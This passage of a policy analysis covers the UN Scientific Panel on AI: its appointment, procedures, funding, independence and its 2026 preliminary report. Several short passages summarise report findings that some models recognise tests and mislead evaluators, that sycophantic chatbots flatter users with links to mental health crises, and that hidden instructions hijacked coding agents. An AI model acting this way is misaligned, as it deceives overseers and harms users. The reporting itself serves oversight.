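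In the autumn the United States repeated the policy in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". By 12 February it had explicitly applied the policy to the Panel. Eight days after the United States lost the vote, Kratsios told an AI summit in New Delhi that the administration had said "many times" that it totally rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026).

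The principle stayed the same from August to February, but the United States went from tolerating the Panel to voting against it. The public record doesn't fully explain the change. Lovelace objected both to the Panel "as currently constituted" and to the names on the list, so it is unclear whether different names would have changed the vote. The simplest explanation is that the administration's position had hardened by the autumn, and the appointments were its first opportunity to go on record against the Panel. The administration may also have disliked particular members, though Lovelace named none.

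### Ukraine's objection to the Russian member

Ukraine abstained because of Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. He works there on "human-centric AI" and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Ukraine's representative said that Neznamov had close links with Russian state institutions, including a management post at a state-owned bank, and that these raised "serious concerns" about a conflict of interest. The United Nations summary of the meeting wrongly describes him as managing the bank itself. In the transcript, Ukraine's representative describes him as one of the managers of one of its divisions.

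The objection has some force, because the Russian state controls Sberbank and a member with a senior job there might find it hard to write freely about, say, the use of AI for surveillance in Russia. But ties to a state are common on the Panel. Yutaka Matsuo chairs a committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Resolution 79/325 does not bar members with such ties and requires only that they disclose their interests. Ukraine would need to show that the Russian state puts more pressure on its experts than the Japanese or Australian governments do. That is very plausible, but Ukraine's representative did not argue this in the speech.

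Ukraine could not reject Neznamov alone because the vote was on the whole list, and it did not want to reject the Panel. Its representative said that Ukraine had supported the Panel's creation during the negotiations. Ukraine also endorsed the European Union's statement, which praised the list for its balance.

### The first meeting and the election of the co-chairs

The members held their first meeting online on 3 March 2026, less than three weeks after their appointment and about four months before the Dialogue in Geneva. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told them that they were "in a race against time" and would have to agree on their working methods, set priorities, form working groups and produce a substantive assessment within a few months. He also reminded them that their assessments had to be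 independent of every government, company and institution, "including the United Nations".

At that meeting they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Electing a Canadian man and a Filipino woman met the resolution's rules on development level and gender balance. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and is the most cited computer scientist in the world. He has also chaired the International AI Safety Report and founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI that is safe by design. Ressa is a journalist who co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021 and teaches at Columbia University. She is not an AI researcher, but the open call had listed disinformation and online harms among the fields of expertise sought.

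Both were well known and had taken public positions. Bengio had told the Security Council in September that he and some 200 others had just called for international "red lines" on AI. This was unlikely to reassure an American government that regarded talk of existential risk as ideology. But nearly all scientists of his standing have a public view on AI risk, and an unknown chair would have had a harder time getting governments to read the report.

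The members could also have elected up to three vice-chairs. That would have been an easy way to add an African or Latin American member to the panel's leadership, since neither region has a co-chair. As of September 2026, the UN listed two co-chairs and no vice-chairs.

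## Who controls the Panel's rules, staff and money

When the members elected Bengio and Ressa in March 2026, the Panel had about four months to write a report and no rules for writing it. Paragraph 2 of resolution 79/325 commits members to "meeting, drafting and reviewing", but the resolution doesn't specify who drafts, who reviews, how many members must agree on a finding, or what happens when someone objects. Unlike the IPCC and the biodiversity panel IPBES, the Panel has no plenary of governments to write such rules, so its co-chairs and any vice-chairs have to both write and apply them, as Oweke pointed out in his June article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

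On 12 February, just after the Assembly appointed the members, the United Kingdom's representative urged them to "agree between themselves" how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish the result, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. On 19 June, when the co-chairs first briefed the Assembly, the United Kingdom asked whether the members would publish their methodology and how they had shared the drafting with people outside the Panel. Neither co-chair answered either question, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). A week after the preliminary report came out, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) still called for a published method. The fullest description of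 the Panel's procedures is therefore the one the co-chairs gave the Assembly in June.

### How the members wrote their first report

The members formed seven working groups, on subjects ranging from AI science to child safety, and ranked the ones they wanted to join. Each group had a volunteer facilitator who kept the work on schedule but had no extra say in decisions. Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings, and all 40 met online every week. At a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, they added an editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. Most members had two or three meetings a week, and they were not paid. The Panel reports that it held more than 60 online meetings in three months, in addition to the Madrid meeting.

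In Madrid the members also discussed what to do if one member's strong disagreement with a conclusion could hold up the whole report. They decided that each member would read the full text at the end and either sign off or refuse, but nobody would have a veto. The report would record any refusal on its last pages. Bengio told the Assembly that nobody had refused. Ressa added that any member could challenge wording, add evidence or register that they could not support a formulation, and that this "dissent stays visible".

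A member's disagreement may be visible to the other members, but not to readers. The published report has only a general disclaimer, which describes a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. A government can't tell from this whether all 40 members accept a particular finding or only 25 do. Bengio said that members sometimes kept to points on which "a sufficient majority" agreed, but he did not say how large that majority had to be. Tucker and colleagues complain that the report smooths over disagreements that the members' mandate requires them to document.

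Ressa said that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", so the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Her phrase suggests that the members left out mainly the more worrying findings, although a search for consensus should exclude views at both extremes. Nobody outside the Panel can check whether they did without a record of who disagreed about what.

### Three ways to write an assessment

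The Panel's approach is one of at least three that governments and scientists have tried. Some experts might want to write that no existing method reliably keeps AI agents under human control, and several governments might dislike that sentence.

At the IPCC, governments help define the questions before scientists draft the chapters. Governments comment on the drafts, and the scientists revise them. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, so a delegation that dislikes a sentence can hold it up until everyone accepts different wording. The scientists remain responsible for the evidence and the drafting. A full cycle takes six to seven years at the IPCC and three at IPBES, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

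This gives governments a strong reason to accept the result, since disowning a summary that their own delegations approved would be awkward. The long review also catches errors. But a seven-year cycle that began in 2019 would have ended in 2026 with answers to questions that governments chose before ChatGPT existed. Oweke adds that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

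The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, gives governments much less power over the text. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain asked for it, and the British government commissioned Bengio to lead it. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one adviser. They could object to the disputed sentence, but Bengio notes that they provided "technical feedback only", and the experts had full discretion over the content.

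The experts produced an interim version in May 2024, a first full report in January 2025 and a second about a year later. Governments saw the work before the public did and could correct mistakes but not delete findings. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page also includes principles and procedures for the advisers, similar to those the United Kingdom has asked the UN Panel to publish. The Safety Report's main weakness is political, because its mandate came from a summit with a limited guest list and most UN members had no adviser of their own. It also covers only general-purpose AI, focusing on capabilities, risks and safety, so it is less useful to a ministry that wants to know whether AI helps farmers.

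The Panel's working group would draft the sentence, other members would challenge it, and all 40 would decide whether to approve the text. Governments would have no say in the wording.

| | IPCC and IPBES | International AI Safety Report | The Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the mandate | Member states | Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit | UN General Assembly |
| Who writes the text | Scientists | Over 100 experts led by a chair | The 40 members, with drafting support |
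| Governments' part in the text | Comment on drafts and approve summaries | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | None |
| Time between reports | Six to seven years (IPCC), three years (IPBES) | About a year | A year |

The Panel is therefore fast and has a broad mandate, but its main weakness is that its work gets too little scrutiny. Review by outside scientists would help more than government approval, because diplomats are not especially good at finding scientific errors. The members have not described any such outside review of their first report. They call the report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", and Bengio told the Assembly that they might set up a mechanism for this. The AI Policy Lab (2025), Tucker and colleagues' Swedish research group, had recommended a separate scientific board for oversight and peer review. Even a few weeks of outside review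 would have been hard to fit into the 2026 timetable, but it should be feasible for the first full annual report, due in 2027.

The members have also favoured speed in their briefs. They released the September brief as an "advance unedited version", according to the United Nations. The UN uses this label for texts its editors have not finished editing, so the label is not evidence that the members skipped any scientific checks.

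The Safety Report and the Panel's report are also closely linked. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, and Balaraman Ravindran, the Panel's Indian member, is an author of both reports. When the United Kingdom asked how the Panel would avoid duplicating the Safety Report, Ressa replied that the members had cited it and relied on its synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. This saves work, but it means governments should not treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation.

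### The Oxford proposal

The design that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative posted in May 2025 falls somewhere between the IPCC's and the Safety Report's. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposes a committee of experts and a council of 40 states that the Assembly would elect for three-year terms. The experts would write the yearly report, drawing on four working groups, and the council would then consider it.

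Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the text would require the agreement of two-thirds of the council, or 27 states. The council would also approve the final report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by the same majority. Under these rules, 27 governments could have rewritten the sentence about AI agents, but a single government could not have blocked it, although one might be able to at the IPCC. The experts' version would be the default text, but the paper does not explain what would happen if fewer than 27 states approved the report.

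Morse and colleagues argued that governments would publicise and use a report they had supported. They thought an AI panel would cover more political ground than a traditional scientific body, and they cited the councils of states that help run the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison is not very convincing, because those organisations set standards for what states should do. States can reasonably vote on such standards, but a vote does not make a statement about research findings more accurate.

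Others saw government influence over the text as a threat to the experts' independence. Oweke writes that richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for it, and the civil society groups that wrote to the co-facilitators in April 2025 worried even about an advisory committee with no power to amend anything. Richer countries may have had a particular reason to object. The Group of 77 makes up more than two-thirds of the Assembly, so a council with the same make-up would give it about 28 of the 40 seats, one more than it would need to amend the report without other countries' votes. The risk was real, although the bloc rarely agrees on everything and the authors wanted the leading AI countries on the council.

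Under the proposal, the working groups would have published their own half-yearly reports as preliminary drafts. This was a good safeguard, since readers could often have seen what the council changed. The footnotes were also a good idea, because they would have let a government put its objection next to the finding without altering what the experts wrote. States adopted neither the council nor the footnotes.

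### Companies

Oweke reports that almost everyone in the negotiations wanted to protect the Panel from large technology companies, but that independence from governments was contentious. The resolution still offers little protection against these companies. The UN General Assembly requires candidates to disclose "all conflicts of interest", whether financial, professional or personal, when they are nominated and, if appointed, on a continuing basis. Paragraph 2 does not name anyone to judge the disclosures, require the UN to publish them, or require a member with a conflict to step aside.

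In June the European Union asked the co-chairs how they managed conflicts of interest and kept members' employers out of the Panel's internal discussions. Ressa listed continuing disclosures, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on access to meetings and documents. She said that when members are worried about undue influence, they raise it among themselves. These precautions are sensible, but they leave the members to judge one another in private.

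Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies, and notes that some of these companies have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. These four can't block a finding, since the Panel has 40 members and they have no veto. The greater risk is that they could influence the details of particular chapters, because members largely chose their own working groups and no published rule stops them from drafting passages about their employers' products. There is no evidence that anyone has abused this. Tucker and colleagues say that the missing information is not evidence of capture.

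Tucker and colleagues compare three stricter systems for handling experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee that reviews confidential forms. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside.

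The committee probably matters more than publishing the declarations. The four's employers are already public, and publication alone would not stop them from writing about those employers. Published declarations would reveal more about the university professors, who make up most of the Panel and may hold shares in the same companies or receive consulting fees or research grants from them.

The Oxford proposal would have gone further and barred anyone working for a company or a government from the expert committee. That rule would have excluded all four, as well as Neznamov of Sberbank. The committee would also have lost some direct knowledge of how companies build AI, although the proposal would have allowed up to three people with industry ties in each working group.

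### Governments

Members are UN "experts on mission", a legal status that gives them some protection from governments, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Tucker and colleagues wrote in July that it was unclear whether states filter the Panel's reports or whether members set their own agenda. The first doubt seems mostly unwarranted. According to the Panel's FAQ, its reports are not subject to UN approval, and the members state in the preliminary report that they had "full discretion" over its content. They chose the working groups' seven themes themselves, but had to present their report on a date set by the Dialogue.

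The June briefing was a modest test of that independence. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc with more than two-thirds of the Assembly's votes, asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". China and the Philippines also asked for recommendations, while India, a member of the same bloc, wanted the Panel to avoid prescribing policy. Bengio answered that the Panel does not make recommendations.

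Governments can still influence which subjects the members study. At the same meeting, the European Union suggested nine topics for thematic briefs, and many developing countries stressed capacity building. By 20 November the members had issued a brief on AI capacity building, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. One of its findings is that developing frontier models is not the only route to AI capacity. Capacity building was the Group of 77's first priority, but it is also an obvious topic for a body that serves 193 countries, so the brief is weak evidence of pressure. The Panel also has to consider what governments want to know if its work is to be useful to them.

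### Staff

Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN itself. Oweke writes that UN bodies with overlapping mandates on AI compete for shrinking donor funds, sometimes by lobbying governments or giving self-serving advice. Governments therefore wanted UN staff to handle administration and logistics but stay out of the Panel's procedures and findings. He writes that governments were also unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

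That office now coordinates it. According to the FAQ, Amandeep Gill, the under-secretary-general who heads the office, is in charge, with staff from ITU and UNESCO and help from elsewhere in the UN. The two accounts are compatible because states never prohibited this arrangement. In paragraph 10, they ask the Secretary-General to provide "appropriate Secretariat support" using capacities from across the UN system, including those of the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI. The word "including" allowed Guterres to put his own technology office in charge and draw on the other agencies.

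The preliminary report lists 21 people in the secretariat. Nine, including Gill, are from the technology office and handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Three from the United Nations University helped edit and draft the text. The remaining nine are rapporteurs from five other UN bodies. Two of these rapporteurs are from the human rights office, which the resolution gives no role.

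According to the FAQ, the secretariat "does not direct" the Panel's scientific work but may provide "substantive support" when the Panel asks for it. That goes beyond the administrative role that Oweke says governments had in mind. Under the Panel's rule for the three drafters, they answer to the Panel on content and to their university only on administrative matters. The report doesn't extend that rule to the rapporteurs or explain what they did. Several rapporteurs work for agencies with their own AI programmes, so the Panel's members should probably apply the same rule to them.

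The secretariat list, which includes only UN staff, may also be incomplete. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, announced that several members of its community had contributed to the report. There is nothing wrong with a co-chair getting help from colleagues, but the United Kingdom had asked about this kind of outside drafting two weeks earlier.

Nobody has shown that UN staff changed a finding. Their influence is more likely to come from knowing UN politics and procedure, because they can shape a good deal by explaining what is possible. The Panel's members are volunteers who mostly meet online, and Oweke notes that most of them lack this knowledge. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat, partly because the technology office has its own policy mandate. Outsiders can also confuse the Panel's work with the secretariat's.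 For example, the UN Innovation Network's library lists the technology office as the UN entity for the brief on capacity building. This is probably a cataloguing convention, but it is unhelpful for a Panel that is supposed to be independent of the UN.

### Money

Paragraph 10 also requires the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources". In UN budgeting, this means the Assembly provides no new money, and the Secretariat has to find staff and services in budgets that states have already approved. The official cost estimate in August 2025 was at most $100,000 a year from 2026, excluding travel. If bringing each of the 40 members to Madrid cost $3,000, which is only a guess, travel for that one meeting would have cost $120,000.

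Donors have to cover much of the rest. Paragraph 11 encourages governments, companies, foundations and others to make voluntary contributions, including for the travel of participants from developing countries. Rev2, the United Nations (2025) draft of 4 June, did not require these contributions to be disclosed. Rev3, the United Nations draft of 24 June, added a provision that they would be "made public in the interest of full transparency", and later versions kept it.

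The preliminary report thanks four donors and says the Panel could not have done its work without them. They are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation created by the founder of eBay. Spain had offered in February to host the first in-person meeting, so part of its contribution was probably in kind. Neither the report nor the FAQ gives amounts, conditions or a total budget. Naming the donors arguably satisfies the wording of paragraph 11, but not its stated purpose, because the list doesn't show whether a donor paid for a few flights or for most of the Panel's work.

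Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that a panel that warns about concentrated AI power depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, disclosed that it had also received Omidyar money. The Panel's dependence on a few donors is probably a bigger problem than who those donors are. Bengio asked governments at the June briefing to keep paying for in-person meetings, and a panel that has to ask for travel money every year has some reason to avoid upsetting its donors.

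Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling contributions so that no single government's money pays for a particular report. Pooling would make it harder for a donor to attach conditions, but with only four donors, losing one large contribution could still put the next meeting at risk.

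## The first report and the Geneva Dialogue of July 2026

The date of the Dialogue set the Panel's first deadline. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first full session alongside an ITU summit in Geneva, which took place in July 2026, four months after the Panel's members first met.

### What the Dialogue is for

Paragraphs 4 to 8 of the resolution contain the Dialogue's mandate. Governments and other groups meet to discuss international cooperation on AI and share what has worked. The stated aims are to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides. The discussions cover seven topics:

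- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in capacity, including computing power and skills in developing countries
- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- whether different countries' approaches to AI governance are compatible
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

Sessions last at most two days and take place alongside existing UN meetings, alternating between Geneva and New York. Each must include a high-level segment for governments, the Panel's presentation and thematic discussions. That is a lot for two days, since three-minute speeches from all 163 countries that came to Geneva would have taken more than eight hours.

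The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The summary is their own account, so it does not commit any government.

The co-chairs of the second session, in 2027, must also hold the consultations on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into the high-level review of the Compact. Under paragraph 8, they must take into account the summaries of earlier sessions and contributions from other stakeholders, but the paragraph does not mention the Panel's reports. Governments can still use the reports, but the resolution does not guarantee that the Panel's findings will be considered in the only intergovernmental agreement it calls for.

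The Assembly launched the Dialogue at an informal meeting in New York on 25 September 2025, more than four months before it appointed the Panel's members. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that some experts at a Brookings Institution meeting in July 2026 thought the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more. This seems to be a misreading of the resolution, which names host events only for 2026 and 2027 but provides for a session every year and sets no end date.

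### A report in 120 days

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the first meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | The Assembly appoints the members | 19 days before |
| 3 March | The members meet for the first time | 0 |
| 19 June | The co-chairs brief the Assembly | 108 |
| 1 July | The Panel publishes its report | 120 |
| 6 July | The co-chairs present it in Geneva | 125 |

The members called the result "preliminary", and in its press release the United Nations (2026) promises a "first comprehensive report" in 2027. It is therefore unclear whether the Panel met its duty to issue an annual report in 2026.

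The July 2026 report probably met the resolution's requirement for an annual report. The resolution calls for one summary report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, with no minimum length or depth, and the July report covers all three. On its website, the Panel calls the 2027 edition its "next annual report", which implies that the 2026 report was the first. If the July report did not count, the co-chairs would also have had no annual report to present in Geneva. The report's label is better read as a warning about depth, because the members state that they covered only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks and will update the report during the year.

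The report has 58 pages and 386 numbered references. It opens with eight general findings, followed by a chapter from each of the seven working groups and a list of gaps in the evidence. The table gives each chapter's main finding and a related figure from the report.

| Domain | Main finding | A figure from the report |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | Progress has not slowed and may be speeding up | Best score on a PhD-level science test: 36% in 2023, about 95% in 2026 |
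| Science, health, education and agriculture | Systems built for one task bring measurable gains in the right conditions | Over 3 million researchers use AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures |
| Economy | Gains depend on skills, data and reorganised work | Two thirds of the world's workers live where the evidence may not apply |
| Security, systems and environment | Agents create many new openings for attackers | Hidden instructions hijacked coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
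| Human rights, information and democracy | Developers can make AI much more persuasive | Extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% |
| Culture, individual flourishing and child safety | AI serves few languages well and exposes children to new harms | 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes |
| Governance and reliability | Rules are fragmented, and few people measure their effects | Over 40 kinds of governance instrument |

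### What the members found

Much of the report depends on the claim that AI is improving faster than people can measure it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, according to the Panel. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

The members give several reasons why tests are becoming less useful. Models may have memorised the answers during training, and many tests have become too easy to separate a good model from a better one. Agents that work for hours with other software are harder to test than chatbots. Developers also hold most of the safety data and decide what to share. Some models can recognise a test, and some can mislead the people running it, and each problem makes the other worse. A good result could therefore come from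 a safe model, or from an unsafe one that noticed the test and behaved well.

Few organisations build the most advanced AI systems. The report counts 107 notable AI models from 2025, of which 59 came from American institutions, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from everywhere else. Companies produced 91% of these models. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%.

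For most UN members, the important consequence is that access to AI does not give them influence over it. A country that relies on foreign models and cloud services may have little control over their safeguards or how well they fit local needs. Language is the clearest example. Machine translation in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

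The evidence on benefits is strongest for systems with a narrow purpose. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved the sight of thousands because clinics already existed to treat those who needed care.

A trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye shows how much the design of an AI tool can matter. During practice, students who used an ordinary chatbot for mathematics did 48% better than students without AI, and those who used a tutoring system that gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than expected, apparently because they had learned less than their practice scores suggested. The tutoring system reduced this problem.

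The members worry most about the risks from agents, because existing oversight methods depend on a person checking what the system does. They also describe fast progress in hacking. On CyberGym, a test in which agents must reproduce 1,507 known software flaws, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Defenders can use the same ability, so the figure indicates the stakes rather than the damage to expect.

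Other harms come from how companies design chatbots for conversation. Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. The members link this to severe mental health crises, including deaths, although some of the evidence comes from allegations in lawsuits. They also cite experiments in which false claims from AI were as persuasive as true ones.

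### The evidence dilemma

The press release describes a "crucial evidence challenge", which the report calls the "evidence dilemma": solid evidence about AI may arrive too late for governments to use. The idea predates the Panel's report, which cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for it.

The dilemma is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but it doesn't show that governments should act early on everything. Whether they should depends on which mistakes they can undo. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, once copies have spread. A regulator can usually withdraw a faulty hiring tool, though it will already have harmed some applicants. Bad laws can also last for decades. The dilemma is therefore a stronger reason for measures that produce evidence sooner, such as incident reporting and independent testing, than for early bans. The members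 take a similar view, calling the problem "serious but not insurmountable" and listing ways to improve measurement.

The report's own figures show how quickly evidence goes out of date. It gives a score of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, but within months Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with the help of tools, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The report puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $25 billion, but by the end of November it was about $50 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026).

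The most important outdated figure is the doubling time for the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The members put it at four to seven months. In November METR, the independent evaluator whose data they had used, estimated about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

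In the ten months between the first report and the May 2027 Dialogue, task length would grow almost threefold if it doubled every seven months, almost sixfold if it doubled every four, and about sevenfold at METR's newer rate. A government that relied on the July report until the next one arrived could be planning for much weaker systems than the ones in use. The Panel can correct outdated findings by issuing thematic briefs between reports.

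### Confidence, balance and advice

The Panel's first report uses ordinary words such as "may" and "suggests" to express uncertainty. It has no equivalent of the IPCC's standard terms, such as "likely" or "high confidence", which let readers compare findings. It lists seven areas where the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs, its use by non-state groups to make biological weapons, and whether governance measures work. The list is candid and useful, but for subjects that are not on it, readers often cannot tell whether a finding rests on ten good studies or one.

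The members are much better at showing disagreement between studies than disagreement among themselves. They report that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15% in relative terms in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. They also set out a cautious forecast, in which AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and a scenario of full automation, in which output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. Governments can use this kind of disagreement because it shows which assumptions to watch.

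Some statements near the front of the report are stronger than the chapters behind them:

- The executive summary describes a tenfold rise in the speed of materials discovery in automated laboratories, but the chapters describe a tenfold rise in the amount of data, which is not the same thing.
- The summary has over 60% of jobs in 2018 as new since 1945, with no country named. The economics chapter has roughly 60% of American employment in jobs that did not exist in 1940.
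- One general finding refers to "documented cases" of deepfakes heavily influencing elections. A later passage explains that experts disagree about AI's part in such cases.

The first slip makes AI look better and the last makes it look worse, so the slips are more likely due to haste than bias. The members define a "balanced" analysis as one without undue optimism or pessimism, which does not require equal space for benefits and risks. By that standard the report is reasonably balanced. Risks take up more of the general findings, but the members give clear evidence for the benefits and explain when they are likely to appear.

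The report is mostly non-prescriptive but lapses in places. For instance, the members write that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to build safer systems. They also suggest that a Global Fund on AI, which they describe as the Secretary-General's proposal, "may help" pay for data and computing power. This second statement is milder but more awkward, because States had removed their commitment to such a fund from the Compact in 2024, and Guterres, whose staff support the Panel, was about to propose one again.

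### The critics

Scientists criticized the report's evidence as well as the Panel's independence and funding. Tucker and colleagues point out that the members warn about developers testing their own systems, yet rely heavily on evidence from developers or groups close to them. This criticism is fair for the passage on Anthropic's Mythos model, where several of the main sources are Anthropic's own publications. It is less fair for their example, the doubling time of task length, because that evidence comes from METR, which is not a developer.

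Tucker and colleagues also think the members emphasize advanced AI and catastrophic risk and treat everyday harms and inequality much more thinly. This is not really true of the report. Most of its chapters on rights, culture and the economy concern existing problems such as discrimination, surveillance, neglected languages and insecure work, while loss of control takes up a few paragraphs. But the critics are right that the report doesn't explain how the members ranked their topics. In Geneva, Anna Korhonen of Finland partly explained the choice for her own working group, saying it had picked four areas that were pressing and had enough evidence for policymaking.

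They also complain that the report dwells on untested ideas for governance and neglects rules already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on algorithms. The members mention some European rules but don't examine in any depth how a major AI law has worked. They acknowledge that evidence on how well governance works is thin, and they plan a brief on the subject.

McNeil (2026), a doctoral researcher in Canada, makes a more political objection in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*. He argues that the Panel cannot be "non-political" when its members decide what counts as an opportunity or a risk. He also sees a contradiction in warning about the power of a few companies while encouraging poorer countries to adopt AI, since adoption usually means buying more from those companies.

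An AI tool can benefit a clinic even if it also makes the clinic dependent on a foreign supplier, and a scientific panel should report both facts. McNeil complains that the members did not recommend reforms to redistribute control over computing power, but this is really a complaint about their mandate. His argument is strongest against the passage on the Global Fund, because technology companies might supply much of the fund's money and equipment.

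### Geneva, 6 and 7 July

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the first session. Their summary lists more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries, which may include people who registered but did not attend. On either count, some of the UN's 193 members were absent, although Guterres told the meeting that "193 nations" were taking part.

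The co-chairs, López and Tammsaar, prepared for the Dialogue with six months of consultations, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs grouped the discussions under four themes: AI's opportunities and wider implications, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight.

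Guterres opened the meeting with three warnings from the Panel's report, about speed, concentrated power and truth, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He then made his own proposals, including a child safety pledge under which companies would test any system that children can reach, prevent it from making sexual images of children, and connect children in distress with a person. He also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that kill without human control. The Dialogue is limited to civilian AI, but Guterres said that "AI does not respect that line".

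The Panel's members spoke less cautiously on stage than they had written in the report. Bengio repeated that policy recommendations were the delegates' job, then gave his own opinion that the present path is "seriously dangerous" and that governments and the public "need to wake up". Balaraman Ravindran, presenting the chapter on security, said the world urgently needed coordinated international standards, whereas the report states only that action on shared standards "could" reduce risks. Ressa asked governments not to wait for certainty, much as Guterres had told them "do not wait" at the report's launch, according to UN News (2026).

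The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. The G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) also recorded her describing AI as a transformative new industry with large benefits if people adopt it widely.

Her presence was consistent with a slight softening of the US position since February, when the United States voted against the Panel's members. In June, a State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on actual harms, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The United States had argued in February that AI was outside the UN's competence. Without naming the United States, Annalena Baerbock, the President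 of the General Assembly, answered that argument in Geneva by quoting the UN Charter, which commits members to cooperate on international economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems.

Other governments said more about AI in general than about the report. The European Union came closest to responding to it, according to Tanner and colleagues, stressing the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warning against a race to the bottom. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in the discussion on divides between countries, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). The South Centre (2026), a policy organisation of developing countries, wanted governments to carry out their existing commitments, with funding and measurable progress. Governments had received the report only five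 days earlier, which may explain why few engaged with its details.

Industry groups wrote the main business statement in June, so it was not a reply to the report either. AFICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) argued that access to technology is not enough without infrastructure, skills, data and governance, which is very close to one of the Panel's findings. Companies and the Panel agree on this partly because it requires little of companies, whereas the additional independent testing that the Panel's members want would require much more.

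### The co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar identified four areas of "emerging convergence", according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI offers large benefits if people weigh them against the risks and countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
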